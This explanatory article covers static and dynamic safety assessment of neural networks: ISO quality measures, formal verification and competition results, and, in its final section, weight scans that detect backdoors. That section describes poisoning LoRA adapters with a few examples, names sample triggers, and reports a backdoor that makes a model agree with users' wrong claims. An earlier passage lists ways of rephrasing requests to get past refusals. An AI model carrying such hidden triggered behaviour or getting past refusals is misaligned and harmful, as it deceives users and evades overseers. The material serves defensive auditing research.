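# Checking the safety properties of AI systems by inspecting weights or by running the model, before and after updates

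## What do static and dynamic assessment mean for software and for a trained model?

Static assessment means judging a system from its structure, without running it on concrete inputs. Dynamic assessment means running the system and observing what it does. Software engineers have long used both. They read a program's source code and count features of it, and they run the program and record how it behaves. Both methods can also be applied to neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots, image classifiers and much other current AI. An engineer can examine a network's internal structure, or run the network to observe behaviour that appears only then. Developers often adjust and replace their networks, so a safety check on one version may not hold for the next. Assessors therefore need to know which safety properties they can establish from the structure alone, which require running the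 network, and how much of each kind of evidence remains valid after a change.

Engineers also separate functional from non-functional properties. A functional property concerns what a system does, such as calculating tax in a payroll program. A non-functional property concerns how the system does it, such as how fast or dependably it runs, or how easily engineers can change it later. ISO/IEC 25010, the International Organization for Standardization's current standard on product quality (ISO, 2023), lists nine characteristics. One is functional suitability, which is whether the functions meet the needs of the intended users. The other eight are roughly what engineers mean by non-functional properties: performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety, which is new in this edition.

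Static and dynamic assessment tend to be used for different kinds of quality. According to *Source code scanners in software quality management*, engineers typically measure functional quality by testing against a specification, while non-functional quality usually concerns the code and its internal structure. This is a fair description of common practice, but for non-functional quality it fails as a rule about what static assessment can measure.

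### Complexity, usability and reliability

Measuring code complexity is a clear example of static assessment, because it doesn't require running the program. A common measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a piece of code. For ordinary code it equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one, so a function with two if-statements scores three. The January 2026 draft of ISO/IEC 25023, the standard on measuring product quality, uses this measure to score a whole program (ISO, 2026). The score is X = 1 − A/B, where B is the number of modules and A is the number whose complexity exceeds a threshold that the project sets. With 200 modules and 10 over the threshold, X is 0.95.

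Usability is at the other extreme. It concerns whether people complete their tasks with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specific context of use, which can only be established by having people use the product, not by reading its code. Reviewers can still inspect the attributes that let users work with a product, which ISO's 2023 standard calls "interaction capability" and treats as a separate quality and a prerequisite for usability. For example, a reviewer can check a design for clear error messages or an undo function before any user sees it.

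Reliability is the capability to perform specified functions under specified conditions, for a specified period, without interruptions and failures. The standard reliability figures come from normal operation. Mean time between failures, for example, is operating time divided by the number of failures, so 1,000 hours with four failures gives 250 hours. Popular summaries tend to associate reliability only with stress tests, which deliberately use harsher loads or inputs than ordinary use, but this is too narrow. Engineers also assess reliability before there is anything to run.

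ISO/IEC 9126, an older family of documents, distinguishes three kinds of measure in its part on external metrics (ISO, 2003). Internal metrics measure the software itself, including things that cannot run, such as a design specification or source code. External metrics measure the behaviour of the system that contains the software, so they need testing or operation. Quality-in-use metrics measure whether specified users reach specified goals in a realistic setting. Reliability has both internal and external metrics, and the companion part on internal metrics (ISO, 2003) groups them under the same headings as the external part, which are maturity (roughly, freedom from faults), fault tolerance and recoverability. Usability also has internal metrics, so the common claim that only dynamic assessment can assess it is a simplification.

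ISO has withdrawn the external part and partly replaced it with ISO/IEC 25023:2016, according to the part's catalogue entry (ISO, 2003). ISO's 2026 draft keeps the division, calling the two kinds of product measure "inherent" and "behavioural". Inherent reliability measures are used during development to predict whether the finished product will be reliable enough. Behavioural measures come from running the product.

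An ISO annex matches each measure to a stage of development, and it assigns 12 of the 14 reliability measures to testing and operation only. The other two, assigned to design and implementation, are the share of detected faults that engineers have fixed and the share of test cases that have exposed a fault. The second is only partly static, since it counts test cases. By contrast, 9 of the 16 maintainability measures are available before testing starts. Engineers can assess reliability both statically and dynamically, but inspecting the software's structure gives them a forecast, and they have to run the software to measure its failure rate.

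The forecast's value depends on how closely structure is linked to behaviour. In 2003 ISO recommended internal metrics with as strong a relationship as possible to the external ones, but acknowledged that a rigorous theoretical model of that relationship is often difficult to design. It suggested instead a hypothetical model whose strength engineers estimate statistically as they use the metrics. Engineers can draw on decades of such use for conventional software but far less for neural networks, whose structure is also much less helpful for predicting behaviour.

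### The quality model for AI systems

ISO maintains a separate quality model for AI, ISO/IEC 25059. The first edition (ISO, 2023), published in June 2023, is still in force, but ISO has marked it for revision. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) adopted it without modification as *EN ISO/IEC 25059* (2024). National bodies finished voting on a draft second edition in March 2026, and ISO lists that draft as the replacement.

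The draft, available as CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, adds six sub-characteristics to the general product model: functional adaptability, user controllability, transparency, robustness, intervenability (the degree to which an operator can step in early enough to prevent harm) and environmental sustainability. Only the last is new since 2023. ISO also altered an existing entry, functional correctness. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page for software architects, quotes the standard's reason: AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". In a payroll program, a wrong result is a fault that somebody fixes. The AI standard accepts some wrong results, so the question becomes how many there are and on which inputs.

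The draft defines robustness as how well an AI system maintains its usual rate of correct results "under any circumstances", and ISO classes it under reliability. The draft adds nothing under maintainability. It does include functional adaptability, the degree to which a system can learn from data or from its own past actions and use the result in later predictions. ISO notes that for some systems high adaptability can make unhelpful outcomes more likely. It is therefore odd that the draft has no AI-specific quality for whether a system keeps the behaviour that was fine before a change.

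### Weights, forward passes and updates

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its architecture is the plan of the chain: how many layers there are and which numbers feed into which. Its weights are the numbers that the arithmetic uses to scale, combine and shift whatever passes through. In the simplest kind of layer, a list of input numbers x becomes a list of output numbers

h = σ(Wx + b)

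where W is a table of weights, b is a list of further weights, and σ is a fixed rule such as "replace negative numbers by zero". Large language models, the networks inside chatbots, stack many layers of more elaborate kinds and can hold hundreds of billions of weights. No programmer picks the values. A training procedure starts from random ones and nudges them, over a vast number of examples, towards values that give better outputs.

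A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. The intermediate numbers it computes, such as h above, are called activations. Activations exist only during a run and vary with the input, while the weights stay the same. To produce a chatbot's reply, software splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the network again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 forward passes.

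An update is any change to a deployed system. The developer may train a new model from scratch or fine-tune the existing one, which means training it further, usually on a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand sample answers in the tone a company wants. Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a model by storing its weights with fewer digits or deleting some of them. Other updates change only what surrounds the network, such as the serving software or the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text. After fine-tuning, an assessor can subtract the old weights from the new ones and study the weight difference. After a change of system prompt, the weight difference is zero, but the chatbot may still behave quite differently.

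A network's weights are like a program's source code in one respect. Together with the architecture, they determine, before anyone runs the network, the probability of every output for any input, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A chatbot's replies also depend on the prompt, on the random choice among likely tokens, and on any filters or tools around the network.

Weights are much harder to read than source code. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers, so a reviewer can learn what each part is for from its names, comments and division into modules, and can find errors by checking lines against the specification. A single weight of 0.0137 in the fortieth layer has no name, and there is no specification that it could violate on its own. Compiled machine code, the form of a program that a processor executes, is more like the weights because it is equally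 complete and nearly as hard to read. But machine code is normally compiled from readable source code, whereas weights are produced from training data and a training program, neither of which states the model's resulting behaviour.

Cyclomatic complexity illustrates the difference between assessing software and assessing a trained model. The program that runs a language model is fairly short and stays the same whatever the weights are. If a network that refuses dangerous requests is trained further to comply with them, its complexity score does not change, because the training changes only the weights, which the score does not measure. Static assessment of a network therefore cannot rely on code metrics and needs methods that examine the weights.

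### Where the boundary runs

For software, ISO distinguishes static from dynamic assessment somewhat loosely. The 2026 draft describes inherent measures as "typically" static and includes simulation among the ways of checking them. Neural networks need a stricter distinction, because several methods that look like inspection involve running the model. An assessment is dynamic if it runs the assessed model on concrete inputs, whatever else the assessor looks at, and static otherwise.

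A network with one unit can illustrate both static and dynamic assessment. Let its output be y = max(0, 2p − 3q + 1), where the inputs p and q each lie between 0 and 1. An assessor who sets p and q to 0.5 and computes y = 0.5 has assessed the network dynamically, by running it, and has learned about one input. An assessor who reasons that the expression is largest when p is 1 and q is 0 knows that y is at most 3 for all of the infinitely many permitted inputs. This is a simple case of formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set. Formal verification counts as static even though it involves a lot of computing.

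Computing statistics on the weights is also static, for example measuring the size of the weights in each layer or of the change in weights between two versions. Reading activations is dynamic, because activations don't exist until the model runs on an input. Similarly, a debugger shows a software program's internal state as it runs, but only for the runs that took place.

Researchers sometimes train a detector on a large collection of other networks, which they can run as often as they like, and then apply it to the weights of a new network that they never run. This is static assessment, because the rule concerns only whether the network being assessed is run.

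An assessor with white-box access can see a model's weights and activations, while one with black-box access sees only its inputs and outputs. Static assessment of a network requires its weights, but dynamic assessment is possible with either kind of access.

| Procedure | Access needed | Runs the assessed model on concrete inputs? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a limit on the output for every input in a stated set | White-box | No | Static |
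| Computing statistics on the weights or on a weight difference | White-box | No | Static |
| Applying a detector, trained on other networks, to the weights | White-box | No | Static |
| Sending prompts and grading the replies | Black-box | Yes | Dynamic |
| Recording activations while the model replies | White-box | Yes | Dynamic |
| Searching for an input that breaks a rule, adjusting it after each run | Either | Yes | Dynamic |

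### One refusal, and what could go wrong with it

Suppose a chatbot should refuse to explain how to make a poisonous gas from household products. The refusal is a functional requirement because it is part of what the system is supposed to do. At least three non-functional questions concern how well the refusal holds up, and people often conflate them under the word "safe".

Robustness is the degree to which behaviour stays acceptable when inputs or conditions are unusual or hostile. Here, the user may rephrase the request by asking in another language, wrapping it in a story, misspelling the key words, or using a program to try hundreds of variants until one works. Even one phrasing that gets the recipe is a failure of robustness, however few people would think of it.

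Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure under stated conditions of use, which here means ordinary traffic in large volume. A power station's reliability is measured over hours of operation, but a chatbot's is more naturally measured per request, as the probability of failure on demand. This is the chance that the system fails on one input drawn from its operational profile, the distribution of inputs it meets in actual use. If users make a million such requests in a year and the probability of failure on demand is one in 100,000, about ten of those requests produce the recipe. The number of test runs needed to support a figure that small is a statistical question.

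ISO places robustness under reliability, but it is better for a safety assessor to treat them separately, because each can be good while the other is bad. A chatbot that fails to refuse harmful requests only when they are written in one unusual cipher may be highly reliable, because almost nobody writes that way. Another chatbot may answer plain requests wrongly once in every thousand tries, because its tokens are chosen randomly, and do no worse under attack. Reliability can also fall without any change to the system, as it would for the first chatbot if somebody published the cipher and users began typing it. ISO notes in its 2023 standard that software does not wear out and that limits on its reliability come from faults in requirements, design and implementation or from "contextual changes", and a change in what users type is one of these contextual changes.

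Behavioural maintainability is the degree to which a system can change without losing behaviour that was meant to stay. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the chatbot next month to be more helpful with chemistry homework. A perfect record of refusals this month and a successful defence against every known rephrasing would not establish that the updated chatbot still refuses, because both results came from testing the old weights.

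The term stretches the usual meaning of maintainability, which for ISO is how effectively and efficiently the people responsible for a product can modify it, including by installing updates. Much of that is about effort, and the older ISO 9126 metrics went further in this direction. Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser (2007) objected that those metrics mostly measured the performance of the maintenance staff and did not measure the source code. The nearest match is modifiability, which ISO's 2026 draft describes as the capability to undergo modification "without introducing defects or degrading existing product quality". One of its two measures is the share of modifications that engineers completed on time without causing an incident or failure. ISO assigns this measure to testing and operation, so it comes from running the modified product.

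Conventional software often takes a lot of effort to change, but a well-built program gives some protection against side effects because its modules are meant to keep a change in one component from affecting the others. Changing a neural network can take little effort, and a small fine-tuning run may be done in an afternoon. But that run can shift every weight in the model. Largely the same weights produce the model's help with chemistry homework and its refusals, and no module boundary separates the two behaviors.

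## What can be proved about a network from its weights?

Finding the largest output of the one-unit network took one line of reasoning, and the answer held for every permitted input. A program called a verifier can produce the same kind of proof for some networks with thousands or even millions of units. Most verifiers rely on abstract interpretation, a technique that computer scientists devised in the 1970s for analysing software without running it. Urban (2024), in *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, dates the technique's first use in analysing the stability of neural networks to 2018.

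### Bounding every possible output

Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with simpler sets that are certain to contain them. In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban illustrates this with four prices: €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35. Rounding each one up to a whole euro gives a total of €16. The true total, €14.20, cannot be higher than that, so a shopper with €16 is certain to have enough. A shopper with €15 gets a warning, although the money would have been enough. Rounding each price up to the next half euro instead gives €15, which removes the warning but makes the arithmetic slightly harder.

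The verifier starts with the network's permitted inputs and computes, for each layer in turn, a set that contains every value the layer could produce. If the property allows every output in the final set, it holds for every permitted input. Otherwise the verifier raises an alarm, which may be false because the set can include outputs that the network never produces.

A verifier is sound if everything it declares proved is true. It is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Rounding up is sound but incomplete. For safety, unsoundness is the worse defect, since an incomplete verifier wastes effort on false alarms while an unsound one can pass a dangerous network. (Statistical scans of the weights come with no soundness guarantee.)

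A small example shows where false alarms come from. Write ReLU for the rule that replaces negative numbers by zero, and let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

Suppose the safety requirement is y ≤ 1.5. The simplest method tracks an interval for each quantity. Since x lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1]. Adding these intervals gives [0, 2] for y, which extends past 1.5, so the verifier reports a possible violation. The requirement actually holds, because y equals the absolute value of x and so never exceeds 1. The method misses this because it bounds the two terms separately, although both depend on the same x and at most one can be positive.

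Interval bounds become looser in deeper networks. Urban's toy network for warning pilots of runway overruns has six inputs, such as weight, speed and wind, and four hidden layers. With every input between −1 and 1, the largest interval bound on a unit grows from about 6 in the first hidden layer to 1,054 in the fourth. The final bounds show only that the difference between the scores for landing and for going around is between −6,171 and 5,000, so they don't establish which score is higher.

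### Tighter bounds and more cases

Splitting the inputs into cases removes the false alarm in the small example. If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], so y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves y ≤ 1.5.

The split worked because it fixed whether each ReLU unit passes its input through or outputs zero. Once every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods find its exact maximum. But k units that are not yet fixed can produce up to 2^k cases, which is about a million for 20 units and about 10^90 for 300.

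Verifiers therefore keep formulas instead of bare intervals, to reduce the number of splits. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between a negative number a and a positive number b, the unit's output never rises above the straight line b(z − a)/(b − a). In the small example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, x cancels and y ≤ 1 follows without a split. *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning* (Urban, 2025) works through a slightly larger network whose first output should always exceed its second. Intervals put the outputs in [0, 10] and [−4, 4], which overlap. Formulas in terms of the inputs narrow these ranges to [2, 8] and [−1, 1], which proves the claim.

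Straight lines still overestimate the output. At z = 0, the line in the small example gives 0.5, whereas the unit outputs 0. The leading verifiers therefore combine bounding with splitting into cases, in a procedure called branch and bound. They compute bounds, split an undecided unit into cases if the bounds are too loose, discard each case that the new bounds settle, and continue with the rest. For ReLU networks the procedure is complete in principle, because in the worst case it decides every unit, but it often runs out of time.

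### Networks, programs and agents

Conventional software faces a harder limit. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide whether an arbitrary program has it. This is because programs can run for ever, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually reach a bad step. Engineers can still prove particular programs safe.

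A ReLU network of fixed size runs for a fixed number of steps, and its units have finitely many on-off patterns. An algorithm could check these patterns one by one, so questions such as "can this output exceed 1.5?" are decidable. However, Katz and colleagues proved in the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex that answering such questions is NP-hard. This means that a method that answered them quickly for every network could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which no fast method is known.

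One of those puzzles is 3-SAT, which asks for a setting of many on-off switches that satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three switches to be in a given position. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that encodes such puzzles as ReLU networks. Each switch becomes an input between 0 and 1. If p, q and r are 1 when their part of a condition holds and 0 when it does not, then ReLU(1 − p − q − r) is 0 when the condition holds and 1 when it fails. Other units can penalise inputs strictly between 0 and 1, since x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Proving that no input satisfies all the conditions then proves that the puzzle has no solution. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and the four best tools on this set solved all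 100 puzzles, some with as many as 100 switches.

One forward pass of a language model is also a fixed computation, but an agent runs the model in a loop, uses the output to call a tool, and feeds the result into the next pass. If the agent can write files and execute code without limit, it can run any program. The question "will this agent ever delete the backups?" then includes the same question about every program it might run, so by Rice's theorem it is undecidable in general. A cap on steps and storage makes the question decidable in principle but not in practice, because the number of cases multiplies with each step and the tools' results come from outside systems that the weights do not describe.

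Even without a loop, the number of possible texts makes proof difficult. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier with only black-box access would, in the worst case, have to try every text in the set. A feasible proof therefore needs a set with structure the verifier can use, such as all strings that match a given pattern.

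### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verification tools. The organisers run every tool on equally expensive hardware. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property that the outputs must have, and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The main track of 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. A year earlier there were 16 groups (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

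The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, which are inputs on which the property fails. The organisers confirmed counterexamples by running the network on them, so they are dynamic evidence by the definitions used here. Several tools look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. Almost a third of the problems come from a single group of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights each. The winner settled all 1,080 of those and 91% of the rest.

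The table gives the winner's results on some of the other groups, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Network | Number of weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice fits the situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate is stable, moves in the right direction or stays in range | 45 | 17 | 0 |
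| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | Output stays close to a simpler model | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Class survives small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Class survives small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Class survives small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Class survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

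ACAS Xu is the field's standard example. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 units, which take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and choose one of five pieces of turning advice. One of the original properties limits the score that the network may give to "clear of conflict" when the intruding aircraft is distant and much slower. Researchers' first runs on these problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, the limit was 116 seconds per problem, and the winner needed about two seconds for many of them. A quarter of the properties were false for the network being checked, so settling every problem does not show that the system is safe.

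A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled all 18 problems on VGG16 but only 123 of 200 (62%) on transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so there are few possible inputs to cover. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, multiply activations by one another, and straight-line bounds fit these products badly. The team that proposed the transformer problems had also removed images for which a simple method could already prove the property, so 62% is not the success rate on a typical image.

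### Certified accuracy

Developers can train networks so that proofs about them are easier to find. The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within a given radius alters the answer. One network in the 2026 competition was trained on CIFAR-10, a common test set of small photographs in ten classes, to keep its answer when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. Its ordinary accuracy was 83.5% and its certified accuracy 66.0%. For a similar network trained for 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Changes of 8 steps are barely visible, so this is a large loss of accuracy for a modest guarantee.

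Some of the shortfall comes from the verifier. A wider version of the first network had higher ordinary accuracy (85.4%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3%). α,β-CROWN reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for 14.3% of the images, so the wider network could be robust on anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6% of them all.

Each of these proofs covers only images close to one particular image, so a new photograph needs its own proof. Proofs can cover a wider range of inputs when the network has few of them. One set of problems in the competition concerns safety properties of controllers over their whole range of states. These controllers have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 weights. The winner settled all 12 problems in this set, six of them with proofs.

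### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from one leading tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any rival. That result is hard to check because the proposers had filtered out most images with known counterexamples. ACT also drew ten penalties on other groups of problems. The organisers would eventually like tools to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check.

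Vibecheck, the runner-up, settled 3,108 problems in the main track with no penalties. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. If coding agents can produce competitive verifiers this quickly, independent checking of the proofs becomes more useful and easier to do.

Rounding leaves a smaller gap. Many verifiers model networks with exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic can fail on the machine that runs the network. Some tools, such as PyRAT, can allow for rounding error in their bounds.

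### Guarantees for language models

Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. Their own proofs concern GPT-2, a small model from 2019, one layer at a time. Researchers often explain such a model by training a simpler stand-in for part of a layer, with units that correspond to recognisable concepts. Ladner and Althoff asked how far the stand-in can depart from the original when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. For each layer, they built a continuous set around the activations of the altered sentences and used a verifier to bound the largest difference anywhere in that set. In later layers, even the smallest possible gap was large, arguably too large for the explanation to mean much. Using the verifier while training one stand-in cut the certified bound by about 90%.

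Their method does not follow the set of altered sentences from the model's input to its output, so it gives no guarantee about what GPT-2 writes. A guarantee that swapping in a synonym never changes GPT-2's most likely next token would be false for many sentences anyway. Replacing one word with a synonym changed that token in 21% of cases.

Two other papers have a similar scope. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies where the first two layers of GPT-2 direct their attention, for all inputs in a small neighbourhood of each of five sample texts. *BlockCert* (2025) attaches a certificate to a simplified version of each transformer block and combines the certificates into one for the whole model.

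The compact proofs approach uses an understanding of how a network works to shorten proofs about it. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers write a program that takes the weights and an explanation of the mechanism, and returns an accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is poor, but a poor explanation makes the guarantee weaker or the calculation longer.

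Gross and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024 with tiny transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Suppose a model is given four numbers from 0 to 63. Running it on all 64^4 inputs, about 17 million, would prove exactly how accurate it is. But if the model works by attending most to the largest number and then copying it, a proof can check those two steps separately. The proof then needs to compare only a few numbers at a time, and 64 numbers form only 262,144 ordered triples. The difference grows quickly as the lists get longer.

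Researchers have since found compact proofs for networks that do modular addition and related algebra. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to going further is that people have so far written every proof by hand. A proof about a large language model would also need a complete explanation of the model to start from, and nobody has one.

### Writing the property down

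Faster verifiers would still need a property to prove. "The answer stays constant within this radius" is easy to state formally. For a given input x and radius ε, it reads:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in each coordinate i, class(x′) = class(x).

Everything in the formula is an input, an output or a number. "The model does not deceive" has no agreed formula, because deception involves what is true, what the speaker believes and what the listener will come to believe. The weights do not define what is true or what the listener will come to believe, and researchers disagree about how to read the speaker's beliefs from a network. The refusal in the earlier example is easier to formalize, but an engineer would still have to define the set of all texts that request the recipe and the set of all replies that give it away.

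A common workaround is to use a second network to define the property. In one group of VNN-COMP problems, a generator draws road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another network checks whether the distance in the picture is right. The winner settled 20 of the 21 problems, but any proofs among them depend on the accuracy of the checking network. Similarly, a proof that a "deception detector" never fires would not rule out deception that the detector misses.

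The sentence classifiers show how much of an intended property its formal version can miss. Some are meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Their designers paraphrased each question, used a separate language model to turn the paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those lists. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It doesn't cover paraphrases that land outside the box or what the chatbot then replies. A counterexample may also be a point that corresponds to no sentence.

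The designers reply that a verified classifier can still be useful as a filter in front of a larger system. This seems right, provided that nobody describes the whole system as verified. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) similarly does not try to verify whole language models. For instance, a solver checks whether a small circuit taken from a transformer makes the same decision as a short reference program on every input in a stated set, and either confirms this or returns a counterexample.

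Narrow properties are most useful when violating them would be dangerous in itself, as with collision advice, or when the rest of the system can be built around them. For an agent that handles money, the property to prove might be about the surrounding code rather than the network itself. Ordinary code between the model and the bank can block any payment that a person hasn't approved, and engineers can prove that it does this whatever the model outputs.

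## Can hidden behaviour be found by scanning or reading weights?

A verifier can only prove a property that somebody has written down, so it is no help against a behaviour that nobody knows about. Software engineers have the same problem with ordinary bugs, and many rely on heuristic bug finders. These tools search source code, without running it, for patterns that are often mistakes, such as an "if" whose condition can never be true. They guarantee nothing, because they may give false warnings or miss real bugs.

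In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), Habib and Pradel measured how many bugs these tools catch. They ran three widely used bug finders on code from 15 Java projects, as it stood before developers fixed 594 known bugs. Together, the tools found 27 of the bugs, or 4.5%. Most of the rest were mistakes about what that particular program should do, which no general pattern describes. Results can be better for a narrower class of bug. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection* (2022), Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner tested six tools on 192 known security flaws and found that they missed between 47% and 80% of them.

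Researchers have mostly used scans of this kind on neural networks to look for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern, the trigger, switches on. An attacker usually installs one by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger, and even a two-token trigger is one of billions of possible phrases. By scanning the weights, an auditor can look for a backdoor without guessing the trigger or running a model they distrust.

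Bug-finding tools check code against lists of patterns that programmers recognise as mistakes. Nobody has such a list for weights, so researchers look for ones that are statistically unusual.

### Classifying adapters by the shape of the update

People who customise a language model often share only their changes, usually as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. A weight matrix in the base model might have 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million numbers. The adapter could instead store two thin matrices, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows, which hold 65,536 numbers between them. The user adds the product of these two matrices, ΔW = BA, to the original matrix. Anyone can upload an adapter to a public repository, and poisoning one takes little effort. Lelle (2026) showed in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that 25 poisoned training examples could produce a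 backdoor that worked every time, while the adapter's accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 95%.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) classify adapters by the shape of ΔW. A rule such as "when this word appears, write that word" is much simpler than most tasks, so they expected it to leave a simpler trace. Any matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each of which responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. Each pattern's strength is its singular value. If a single simple rule dominates an update, one singular value should be much larger than the others.

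Their detector looks at one layer of the model and at the four matrices there that control how information moves between positions in the text. For each matrix it computes five statistics:

- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the update
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

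For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a largest share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64. Values of 4, 3 and 3, which have the same total, give a largest share of 0.4 and an entropy of 1.09.

Five statistics for each of four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression, trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the adapter is poisoned. The detector flags every adapter whose probability exceeds a threshold. It correctly classified all of the 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters, which were not used in training. This held in each of three model families, with base models of 2 to 3 billion weights.

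The result is strong, but the test was fairly easy because the new adapters had the same two triggers as the ones the detector was trained on, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The score therefore does not show how well the detector would do on an unfamiliar attack. An auditor also needs a new set of labelled adapters for each model family, because the most informative statistic varies. It was the largest share for Qwen models, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. When the detector flags an adapter, it does not identify the trigger or what the trigger does.

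### Ranking tokens to find the trigger

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scan meant to identify the trigger. The auditor has the suspect model, its base model and about six clean fine-tunes of the same base, but no poisoned examples. The scan has five steps.

1. Subtract a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, which gives a weight difference ΔW for each matrix.
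2. For every token k in the vocabulary, find the list of numbers x(k) that the matrix normally receives when that token comes up. This requires running the base model, which the auditor trusts, on the token after a few neutral openings such as "In the year".
3. Multiply ΔW by x(k) and measure the length of the result. This score, s(k), shows how much fine-tuning changed the matrix's response to that token.
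4. Make the same calculation for pairs of clean fine-tunes, and express the suspect's score as a number of standard deviations above the clean average: z(k) = (s(k) − average) / standard deviation.
5. Repeat this at several places in the early layers, keep each token's highest z, discard punctuation and short fragments, and report the token that comes out on top.

The fourth step is essential because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to change the response to the same tokens. Suppose one token scores 9 in the suspect model, but clean models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 1, so its z-score is only 0.2. Another token scores 5, but clean models average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z-score is 6 and it ranks far higher. In a comparison on three backdoors, the scan found all three triggers with this step and none without it.

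The scan is static, meaning it never runs the suspect model. In one of Khilar's examples, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the scan ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the formula before building the test backdoors, although later experiments with some of them influenced which layers the scan covers. The top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two models with fewer than 500 million weights each. All 14 made the model agree with a user's wrong suggestion about a capital city, so the test covers many triggers but only one hidden behaviour.

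A named token is much more useful than a flag, because the auditor can then run the model on likely phrases that contain it. The scan detects a trace of the training that installed the backdoor, rather than the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of the triggered prompts. In another model, the scan still ranked the trigger first even though the backdoor had stopped working.

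Khilar also used the highest z as a general alarm for backdoors. The alarm wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained more gently than the comparison models. Rescaling each weight difference to a standard size removed both false alarms.

### Training a language model to read weights

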